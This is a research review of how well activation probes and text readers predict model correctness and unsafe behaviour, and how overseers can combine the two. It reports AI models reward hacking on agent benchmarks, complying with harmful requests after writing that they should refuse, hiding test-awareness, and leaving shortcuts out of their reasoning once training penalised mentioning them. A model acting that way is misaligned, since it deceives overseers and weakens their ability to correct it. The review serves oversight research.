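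Some kinds of difficulty may instead be easier to read from the activations of larger models. In *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025), Lugoloobi and Russell trained probes on 60 models to predict how hard a problem is. For competition mathematics rated by students' results, the rank correlation between predictions and ratings rose from about 0.82 in small models to 0.89 in large ones. For school mathematics rated by how well other language models did, the correlation reached only 0.58 and barely improved with size. The two ratings cover different problems, so the contrast could come from the problems rather than the source of the ratings. Even a perfect estimate of what people find hard would become less useful as models solve more of those problems.

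### More reasoning with the same weights

Some models let the user change how much they reason, so the effect of reasoning length can be studied separately from the effect of size. Tao and colleagues found that turning on Qwen3's reasoning mode improved its text-based confidence at every size, and that the 4-billion-parameter model with reasoning matched or beat the much larger GPT-4.1. This agrees with the experiments in which forcing a model to reason longer improved its stated confidence.

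Probes that read only the prompt show the opposite trend. Lugoloobi and colleagues ran GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model with 20 billion parameters, at low, medium and high reasoning effort. At each setting the model answered every mathematics problem five times, and the probes predicted whether its most common answer would be right. They used activations from the last few tokens of the prompt, before the model had written anything. These are the AUROCs, averaged over three sets of problems:

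| Predictor | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Nonlinear probe | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| Word frequencies in the question | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Length of the question | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.46 |
| *Share of problems solved* | *86.6%* | *91.4%* | *92.0%* |

Because the nonlinear probe recovers much of the loss, Lugoloobi and colleagues conclude that at high effort the signal is still present but no longer linear. The evidence for this is weak. One of the three sets, AIME 2025, has only 30 problems, and the high-effort model solved 28 of them (93.3%). With just two wrong answers, moving one from the bottom of the ranking to the top would change the AUROC for that set by 0.5. If the three sets count equally, the average would change by 0.17, which is more than the difference between 0.64 and 0.76.

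The nonlinear probe also failed to help on a larger test of 2,975 competition problems, where the researchers used both probes to predict the share of the five answers that were right. The linear probe's rank correlation fell from 0.58 at low effort to 0.50 at medium and 0.40 at high. The nonlinear probe's was 0.44 at low and medium effort and 0.11 at high. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that nonlinear probes had higher calibration error than linear ones in every subject, with 600 training examples per subject.

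The decline is better supported, since it appears in both mathematics tests. But the word-frequency classifier got worse too, and the linear probe's lead over it shrank only from 0.10 to 0.06. So most of the decline seems to have come from success becoming harder for any method to predict from the question. Part of it may also be statistical, because five attempts can't measure the differences between problems well when nearly every problem has a success rate close to 1. On programming tasks, where more effort raised the share solved only from 77% to 79%, the linear probe's score didn't decline steadily (0.71, 0.67 and 0.69).

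The same hidden states still reflected what people find difficult, and the probes' correlation with students' results was 0.84 at low effort and 0.83 at high. The model also wrote longer traces for problems that people find hard, including many it could solve, but longer traces still had lower success rates.

Even imperfect probes can save money. Lugoloobi and colleagues used them to choose one of five combinations of model and reasoning effort for each problem. On MATH, this matched the 92% accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B at high effort and cost about 70% less.

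### What a probe before the answer has to miss

A probe that reads only the prompt gives every attempt at a question the same score. Let $s(q)$ be the model's chance of answering question $q$ correctly, and let $Y$ be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The variation in $Y$ then has two parts:

$$\text{Var}(Y) = \text{Var}\bigl(s(q)\bigr) + \mathbb{E}\bigl[s(q)\,(1 - s(q))\bigr]$$

Even a perfect probe on the prompt can explain only the differences between questions, not those between attempts at the same question.

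Suppose a model without reasoning always solves half of its problems and never solves the rest. A probe on the prompt could in principle predict its success with an AUROC of 1. Now suppose that with reasoning, the same model solves each problem in 80% of attempts. Its accuracy rises from 50% to 80%, but no probe on the prompt can do better than an AUROC of 0.5, because whether an attempt succeeds depends entirely on what happens during the reasoning.

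Removing the randomness from sampling only partly solves the problem. If the model always picks the most probable token, the prompt and the weights determine the whole trace, including any sign error in the 200th step. But the hidden state at the end of the prompt comes from a single pass through the layers, and generating the trace takes thousands more, which a small probe can't carry out in advance.

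How much reasoning affects the answer depends on the task. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) stopped two Qwen2.5 models after each step of 200 school mathematics problems and asked for the answer. The answer was rarely available early and emerged gradually. A probe may still predict whether the model will succeed before the answer can be predicted, as David's did from the first few tokens. In Sarfati and colleagues' forecasting study, by contrast, reasoning changed few answers, and a probe at the end of the prompt did about as well as a later one. Longer reasoning could even make success easier to predict if it made the model succeed or fail more consistently on each question.

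The obvious remedy is to record the activations later. In *HARISSA* (2026), a probe that reads the hidden state after the answer predicts correctness better than one that reads it before. Again, how much the earlier probe misses depends on the subject. A classifier that sees only the question's text has an AUROC of 0.74 on varied reasoning tasks but 0.53 on medical questions, where success depends more on whether the model knows a particular fact.

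Lugoloobi and colleagues did not probe during or after the reasoning, so we can't tell from their study whether a later probe would recover the lost accuracy. Running GPT-OSS-20B at the same three effort levels and probing at the end of each trace would answer this. The experiment should also include a trained text reader, since it would have the whole trace to read at that point.

### Which model sizes researchers have tested

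Most direct comparisons between activations and text use open models with about 2 to 32 billion parameters. Researchers have probed larger models, but often to predict something other than whether a finished answer is right:

| What the probe predicts | Largest model | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the model's forecast is right | GLM-4.5-Air, about 106 billion parameters | Sarfati and colleagues |
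| Whether the model will answer correctly, from the question alone | Llama 3.3, 70 billion | Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues |
| Whether a supplied statement is true | Qwen2.5, 72 billion | Wu and Wei |
| How difficult a problem is | Qwen2.5, 72 billion | Lugoloobi and Russell |
| Which option the model will choose | DeepSeek-R1, 671 billion | Boppana and colleagues |

GLM-4.5-Air is the main exception, although it uses only about 12 billion of its parameters for each token. DeepSeek-R1 is far larger, but its probe did not predict correctness.

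Boppana and colleagues also compared DeepSeek-R1 with four smaller models trained on its output. On MMLU-Redux, probes generally predicted the final choice earlier in larger models. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the probe started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the trace. The models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters gave largely similar results. A larger model probably knows more of the answers before it starts reasoning, so its choice is predictable for more of the trace.

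No one seems to have published results from a correctness probe on a current frontier model. Only the developers, or people they give access to the hidden states, could run such a probe.

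## What should an overseer do when the readouts disagree?

When a text-based and an activation-based readout disagree about an answer, the overseer usually has good reason to check the answer. The reason is weaker if the two readouts tend to miss the same mistakes, because adding the second one then finds few new mistakes, even if it is accurate on its own.

### Two readouts on 1,000 answers

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 200 are wrong. A text reader and a probe each flag 60% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones. Suppose also that, within each of these two groups, whether one readout flags an answer is independent of whether the other does. Both readouts then flag the same 0.6 × 0.6 × 200 = 72 wrong answers and 0.1 × 0.1 × 800 = 8 right ones.

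| Flagged by | Wrong answers | Right answers | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both readouts | 72 | 8 | 90% |
| Text reader only | 48 | 72 | 40% |
| Probe only | 48 | 72 | 40% |
| Neither | 32 | 648 | 5% |

The text reader alone would miss 80 mistakes. Adding the probe reduces this to 32 but gives the overseer more answers to check, so a fair comparison keeps the number of checks the same. Checking all 320 answers flagged by either method finds 168 mistakes. Checking the text reader's 200 flagged answers and 120 others at random would find about 132.

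Now suppose the probe has the same detection and false-alarm rates as before but flags exactly the same answers as the text reader. The two readouts never disagree, so the probe adds no information.

In a third possible case, the readouts miss the same 80 wrong answers but raise false alarms independently. They disagree about 144 answers, all of which are right. An overseer who checked only the disputed answers would find no mistakes, even though 11% of the answers that neither readout flagged would be wrong. The probe is still useful, but only for clearing right answers that the text reader flagged.

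If each readout misses a share $m$ of the wrong answers and their misses have a correlation of $\rho$, the share that both miss is

$$P(\text{both miss}) = m^2 + \rho\,m(1-m)$$

With $m = 0.4$, both readouts miss 32 of the 200 mistakes when $\rho$ is 0, 56 when it is 0.5 and 80 when it is 1. The correlation $\rho$ can matter more than either readout's accuracy. A better probe that flags 80% of the mistakes would still leave 40 undetected if the text reader also missed those 40, which is more than the 32 left by the weaker probe with independent errors.

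### Who has measured the overlap

No one seems to have directly measured this correlation for a correctness probe and a capable reader of the same reasoning. Li and colleagues gained little by adding hidden states to other signals, which suggests a lot of overlap, but the gains may also have been small because their baseline left few mistakes to catch.

The closest measurement comes from *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues, 2026), which predicted from the prompt and the reasoning whether seven reasoning models would give a harmful response. Three language models that read the traces had AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.88. Probes that pooled hidden states over the whole trace, trained on the models' own responses, reached 0.93 to 0.97. The text readers had no such training, so the gap probably overstates the advantage of activations.

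In 3% to 12% of cases, depending on the model and dataset, the trace was misleading about the response, for example when a safe-looking trace preceded a harmful response. The probes caught roughly 40% of these cases at a false-alarm rate of 5%, so they found many that a text reader would be likely to miss. But a probe with an AUROC of 0.95 should catch about 75% of all harmful responses at that false-alarm rate, if its scores for harmful and safe responses form bell curves of equal width. The lower rate on the misleading cases suggests that the probes and the text fail on some of the same cases. This comparison is rough because some of the probes were much less accurate on one of the datasets.

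An overseer can estimate the overlap by checking a random sample of answers that neither readout flagged. In the example, a sample of 200 would contain about 9 mistakes if the errors were independent and about 20 if the readouts always flagged the same answers. The overseer can't detect this difference by checking only the disputed answers.

### Choosing a response

Whether an answer is worth checking depends on the chance $p$ that it is wrong, the cost $c$ of a check and the loss $L$ from an undetected mistake. If a check always finds and fixes the mistake, it is worthwhile when

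$$p > \frac{c}{L}$$

Suppose accepting a wrong answer is ten times as bad as having to check an answer, so the overseer should check any answer with more than a 10% chance of being wrong. If the readouts' errors are independent, the overseer should check the disputed answers and accept the ones that neither readout flagged. If the readouts miss the same wrong answers but raise false alarms on different correct ones, the overseer should accept the disputed answers and check the ones that neither flagged.

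An overseer can resolve some disagreements without checking the answer. If a probe gives low scores to nearly every answer in a new subject, its probability scale has probably shifted, and the overseer can use a few labelled answers to set a new cut-off. A score from a single token can also be noise. Chrabąszcz and colleagues found that such scores changed by 0.26 on average from one token to the next, so an overseer should use a probe that pools many tokens.

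The responses to the remaining disagreements depend on what else the overseer can learn cheaply:

| Disagreement | First response | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Text sounds sure, probe has doubts | Resample the answer | Abstain or use a stronger model if the samples differ; check against an outside source if they agree |
| Text sounds unsure, probe is confident | Investigate the step that the text doubts | Accept the answer if the step holds up; otherwise resample or send it to a person |
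| Trace supports one answer, model gives another | Investigate the end of the trace | Resample if the model made a slip |

Resampling can't expose a mistake that the model makes every time. If ten samples agree on an answer but a probe still indicates uncertainty, the overseer needs evidence from outside the model, such as a reference work or a test of the code.

*Abstaining* makes sense when nobody can check the answer. In the example with independent errors, withholding the 80 answers that both readouts flag lowers the error rate among the rest from 20% to 14% and loses only 8 right answers. An overseer who also withholds every disputed answer automatically lowers the error rate to 5%, but loses 152 right answers in total.

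*Investigating the trace* works best when someone can redo the doubtful step. It can't reveal influences that the trace omits, such as the influence of some news articles on the forecasts in Sarfati and colleagues' study.

Sending the answer to a person usually takes more resources than any other response. It helps most when the person can bring new evidence, for example by looking up a date or running a program. A person who just reads the trace adds another reading of the text, possibly a poor one.

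### From wrong answers to unsafe ones

Chan, Yong and Bach (2025) found evidence that people can be poor at reading reasoning traces, reported in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* They gave open reasoning models harmful requests, such as how to smuggle drugs across a border, and predicted from the reasoning whether the model would refuse or comply. The traces often contain signs of both refusal and compliance. In one example, the model writes that the request is illegal and that it should not answer, then gives the instructions anyway.

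Their probe was a logistic regression on the final layer's hidden state at the end of a sentence, compressed to 50 dimensions. They compared it with language models that they prompted to read the trace, with ModernBERT, a newer version of BERT that they fine-tuned on the same task, and with classifiers built to recognise harmful text. They scored each method by F1, which combines precision $P$, the share of predicted refusals that were real, with recall $R$, the share of real refusals that the method predicted:

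$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

These are the F1 scores, in percent, for a model with 7 billion parameters on three sets of harmful requests:

| Predictor | StrongReject | SORRY-Bench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 69.1 | 71.1 | 73.7 |
| GPT-4.1-nano, prompted | 52.1 | 50.9 | 55.0 |
| Harmful-text classifier on the full trace | 51.8 | 52.0 | 58.7 |
| ModernBERT, fine-tuned | 43.6 | 31.9 | 65.0 |

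Seven computer science graduate students judged 60 cases and did worse than a probe trained on 100 examples. GPT-4.1, with the same 100 examples in its prompt, also did worse than the probe. The students who had seen the labelled examples did worse than those who had not, and their comments in interviews suggested that they had picked up superficial cues, such as the length of the trace. The size of the gap is uncertain with so few people and cases, but the result is a reason not to treat human review of a trace as the correct answer.

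Chan and colleagues' conclusion that the probe beats every text-based method is too strong for two models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. For the Llama version, the probe had the best F1, at 58.0, but a harmful-text classifier applied to one paragraph at a time had a larger area under the precision-recall curve (61.1 against 54.2). That area covers all cut-offs, so the classifier ranked the cases better, and the probe's lead in F1 depended on where the cut-offs were set. For the Qwen version, the two areas were almost equal.

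The probe could also predict a response early, for instance from the first 20 sentences of a trace when the response came up to 50 sentences later. An overseer could use this to stop the model before it writes anything harmful. Some of the early signal may come from the request itself, just as some of the signal in correctness tests comes from the difficulty of the question.

Unsafe responses are also usually rarer than incorrect ones, although most responses in this study were unsafe because every request was harmful. Suppose that one response in 1,000 is unsafe, and that two independent monitors have the same detection and false-alarm rates as in the first example. Out of a million responses, both monitors would flag 360 unsafe ones and 9,990 safe ones. Only 3.5% of the responses flagged by both would be unsafe, compared with a 90% chance of a mistake when both monitors flagged an answer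 in the first example.

### Monitors for reward hacking

Some misbehaviour is common enough for this to matter less. *Reward hacking* means getting a high score on a task by a shortcut, such as copying the answer key, instead of doing what the developer wanted. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports it in 50% to 96% of runs by three open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three benchmarks for agents. Besides break-ins and stolen answers, these figures include copying a remembered solution after being told to solve the problem independently, and reasoning about hidden tests.

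The researchers computed a direction by taking the average hidden state on simple coding examples with reward hacking and subtracting the average on examples without it. To check what the direction represents, they searched internet text for passages that activated it strongly. One passage described computers built to do well on speed tests instead of ordinary work, and another described a program that cheated by hiding information in an image.

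The probes worked on tasks unlike their training examples and caught cases that language models reading the reasoning missed. How much the probes add depends on how many such cases they catch and how many false alarms come with them.

### Why a correctness probe is not a lie detector

A correctness probe compares a model's output with the right answer, whereas a lie detector has to compare it with what the model represents as true, assuming the model represents anything clearly enough to call a belief.

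| | The answer is right | The answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The model says what it represents as true | Ordinary right answer | Honest mistake |
| The model says something else | Attempted lie that happens to be true | Lie |

A perfect correctness probe would flag every wrong answer (the right column), while a perfect lie detector would flag every lie (the bottom row). Both would flag a lie that is also false, but only the correctness probe would flag an honest mistake, and honest mistakes make up most of the wrong answers in correctness studies.

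Real probes can do worse on lies than this table suggests. A correctness probe learns mainly from honest mistakes, and much of its success comes from recognising questions that the model can't answer. A model that deliberately gives a wrong answer may be able to give the right one, so the probe could give the lie a high score because the question is easy. This is a second reason not to call Sarfati and colleagues' probe a "lie detector".

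To train a lie detector, researchers need examples in which they know what the model represents as true and know that it says something else. Instructing a model to lie produces such examples, but a probe trained on them might detect only the instruction to lie.

### Translating activations into text

A probe gives the overseer a score without a reason. *Natural language autoencoders*, which the AI company Anthropic introduced in May 2026, instead describe an activation in words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build one from three copies of the same model:

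1. The original model reads a text, and the researchers record a hidden state $h$ from a layer past the middle.
2. A second copy, the *verbalizer*, receives $h$ in place of a token and writes a description $z$.
3. A third copy, the *reconstructor*, sees only the description and tries to reproduce $h$.

Training adjusts the verbalizer and reconstructor to reduce the squared distance between the original hidden state and its reconstruction. The reconstructions in the study explained 60% to 80% of the variance in the hidden states.

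This objective doesn't require a description to be true, or even readable. The researchers kept the descriptions readable by first training both copies on summaries of the text and then penalising large changes from that starting point. The descriptions still contain invented details. For example, one description of a rhyme about a carrot and a rabbit mentioned a phrase about a white jacket that wasn't in the rhyme. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that a description's general theme is usually right even when a detail is wrong, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs across several neighbouring tokens.

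A good way to use a description is as a lead to check by other means. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model took the user for a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer.

The method can also find suspicions that the model doesn't express. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that in 16% of runs on a test of destructive coding actions, the descriptions suggested that Claude suspected it was being tested, though it never wrote this. The figure was 26% on a standard coding benchmark and below 1% in real conversations. Nobody can observe the model's suspicions directly, so the best available check is whether the figure changes as expected, and it did fall when the researchers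 made the tests more realistic. But the verbalizer, which writes the descriptions, is also a language model, and it might infer that an artificial situation is a test even if the original model had not.

In another test, auditing agents had to discover the hidden motive behind a model's odd habits, such as adding chocolate to every recipe. They succeeded less than 3% of the time without the descriptions and 12% to 15% of the time with them, even when they didn't have the model's training data. The benefit is less clear for ordinary mistakes. In Karvonen and colleagues' study, tools that describe activations didn't help Claude Opus 4.8 predict another model's behaviour.

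Each description takes hundreds of tokens, so running the method on every token of a long trace is impractical. An overseer could run a probe, which takes little compute, on every answer and generate descriptions only when the probe and the text disagree. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

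### Who can use each readout

More people can check a model's text than its activations. If the developer provides a reasoning trace, a customer, an outside auditor or a court can read it without the weights and dispute a particular step. The reader can even be a weaker model. In *CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 paper from OpenAI, GPT-4o detected reward hacking in the reasoning of the stronger o3-mini. Reading the reasoning could work far better there than looking only at the model's actions and outputs.

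Monitoring the text is easy to set up because a prompted reader needs no labelled data, but it can be expensive at scale. Goodfire argues that having a second language model judge every output is too slow and expensive for agents that write huge numbers of tokens. A trained probe adds almost no computation, because the model has already computed the activations it uses. It can also raise an alarm before the model has written anything suspicious.

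### When training changes the text

A text-based monitor depends on the model continuing to write down what matters. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by many researchers at AI companies and research groups, calls this kind of monitoring promising but possibly fragile, and recommends using it alongside other safety methods.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how a model's written reasoning can become less reliable. In one training run at Google, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the written reasoning as well. The share of shortcuts the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end.

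Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) adds that words about such shortcuts became 61% less frequent, while features of the solutions that indicate shortcuts became 26% more common. If those features accurately reflect the number of shortcuts, there were 126 by the end for every 100 at the start, and the number left unmentioned rose from about 11 to 46. An overseer who counted only suspicious words would have concluded that the model was improving.

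The run was small and did not produce a released model. But in a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the change. Google cites the result as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

The text may become less informative even without such a penalty. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) warns in its *Technical primer* (2026) that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade. This makes activations more important as a second readout, but training against any monitor can degrade it, including one that reads activations.

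Training can also make the readouts agree without correcting the mistake. A model that learns to state a probe's score as its own confidence, as in Xi and colleagues' study, also learns the probe's errors. The probe's agreement with the stated number is then no longer independent evidence that the number is right. The overseer needs another readout that was not used in the model's training, such as a separate model that checks the reasoning.
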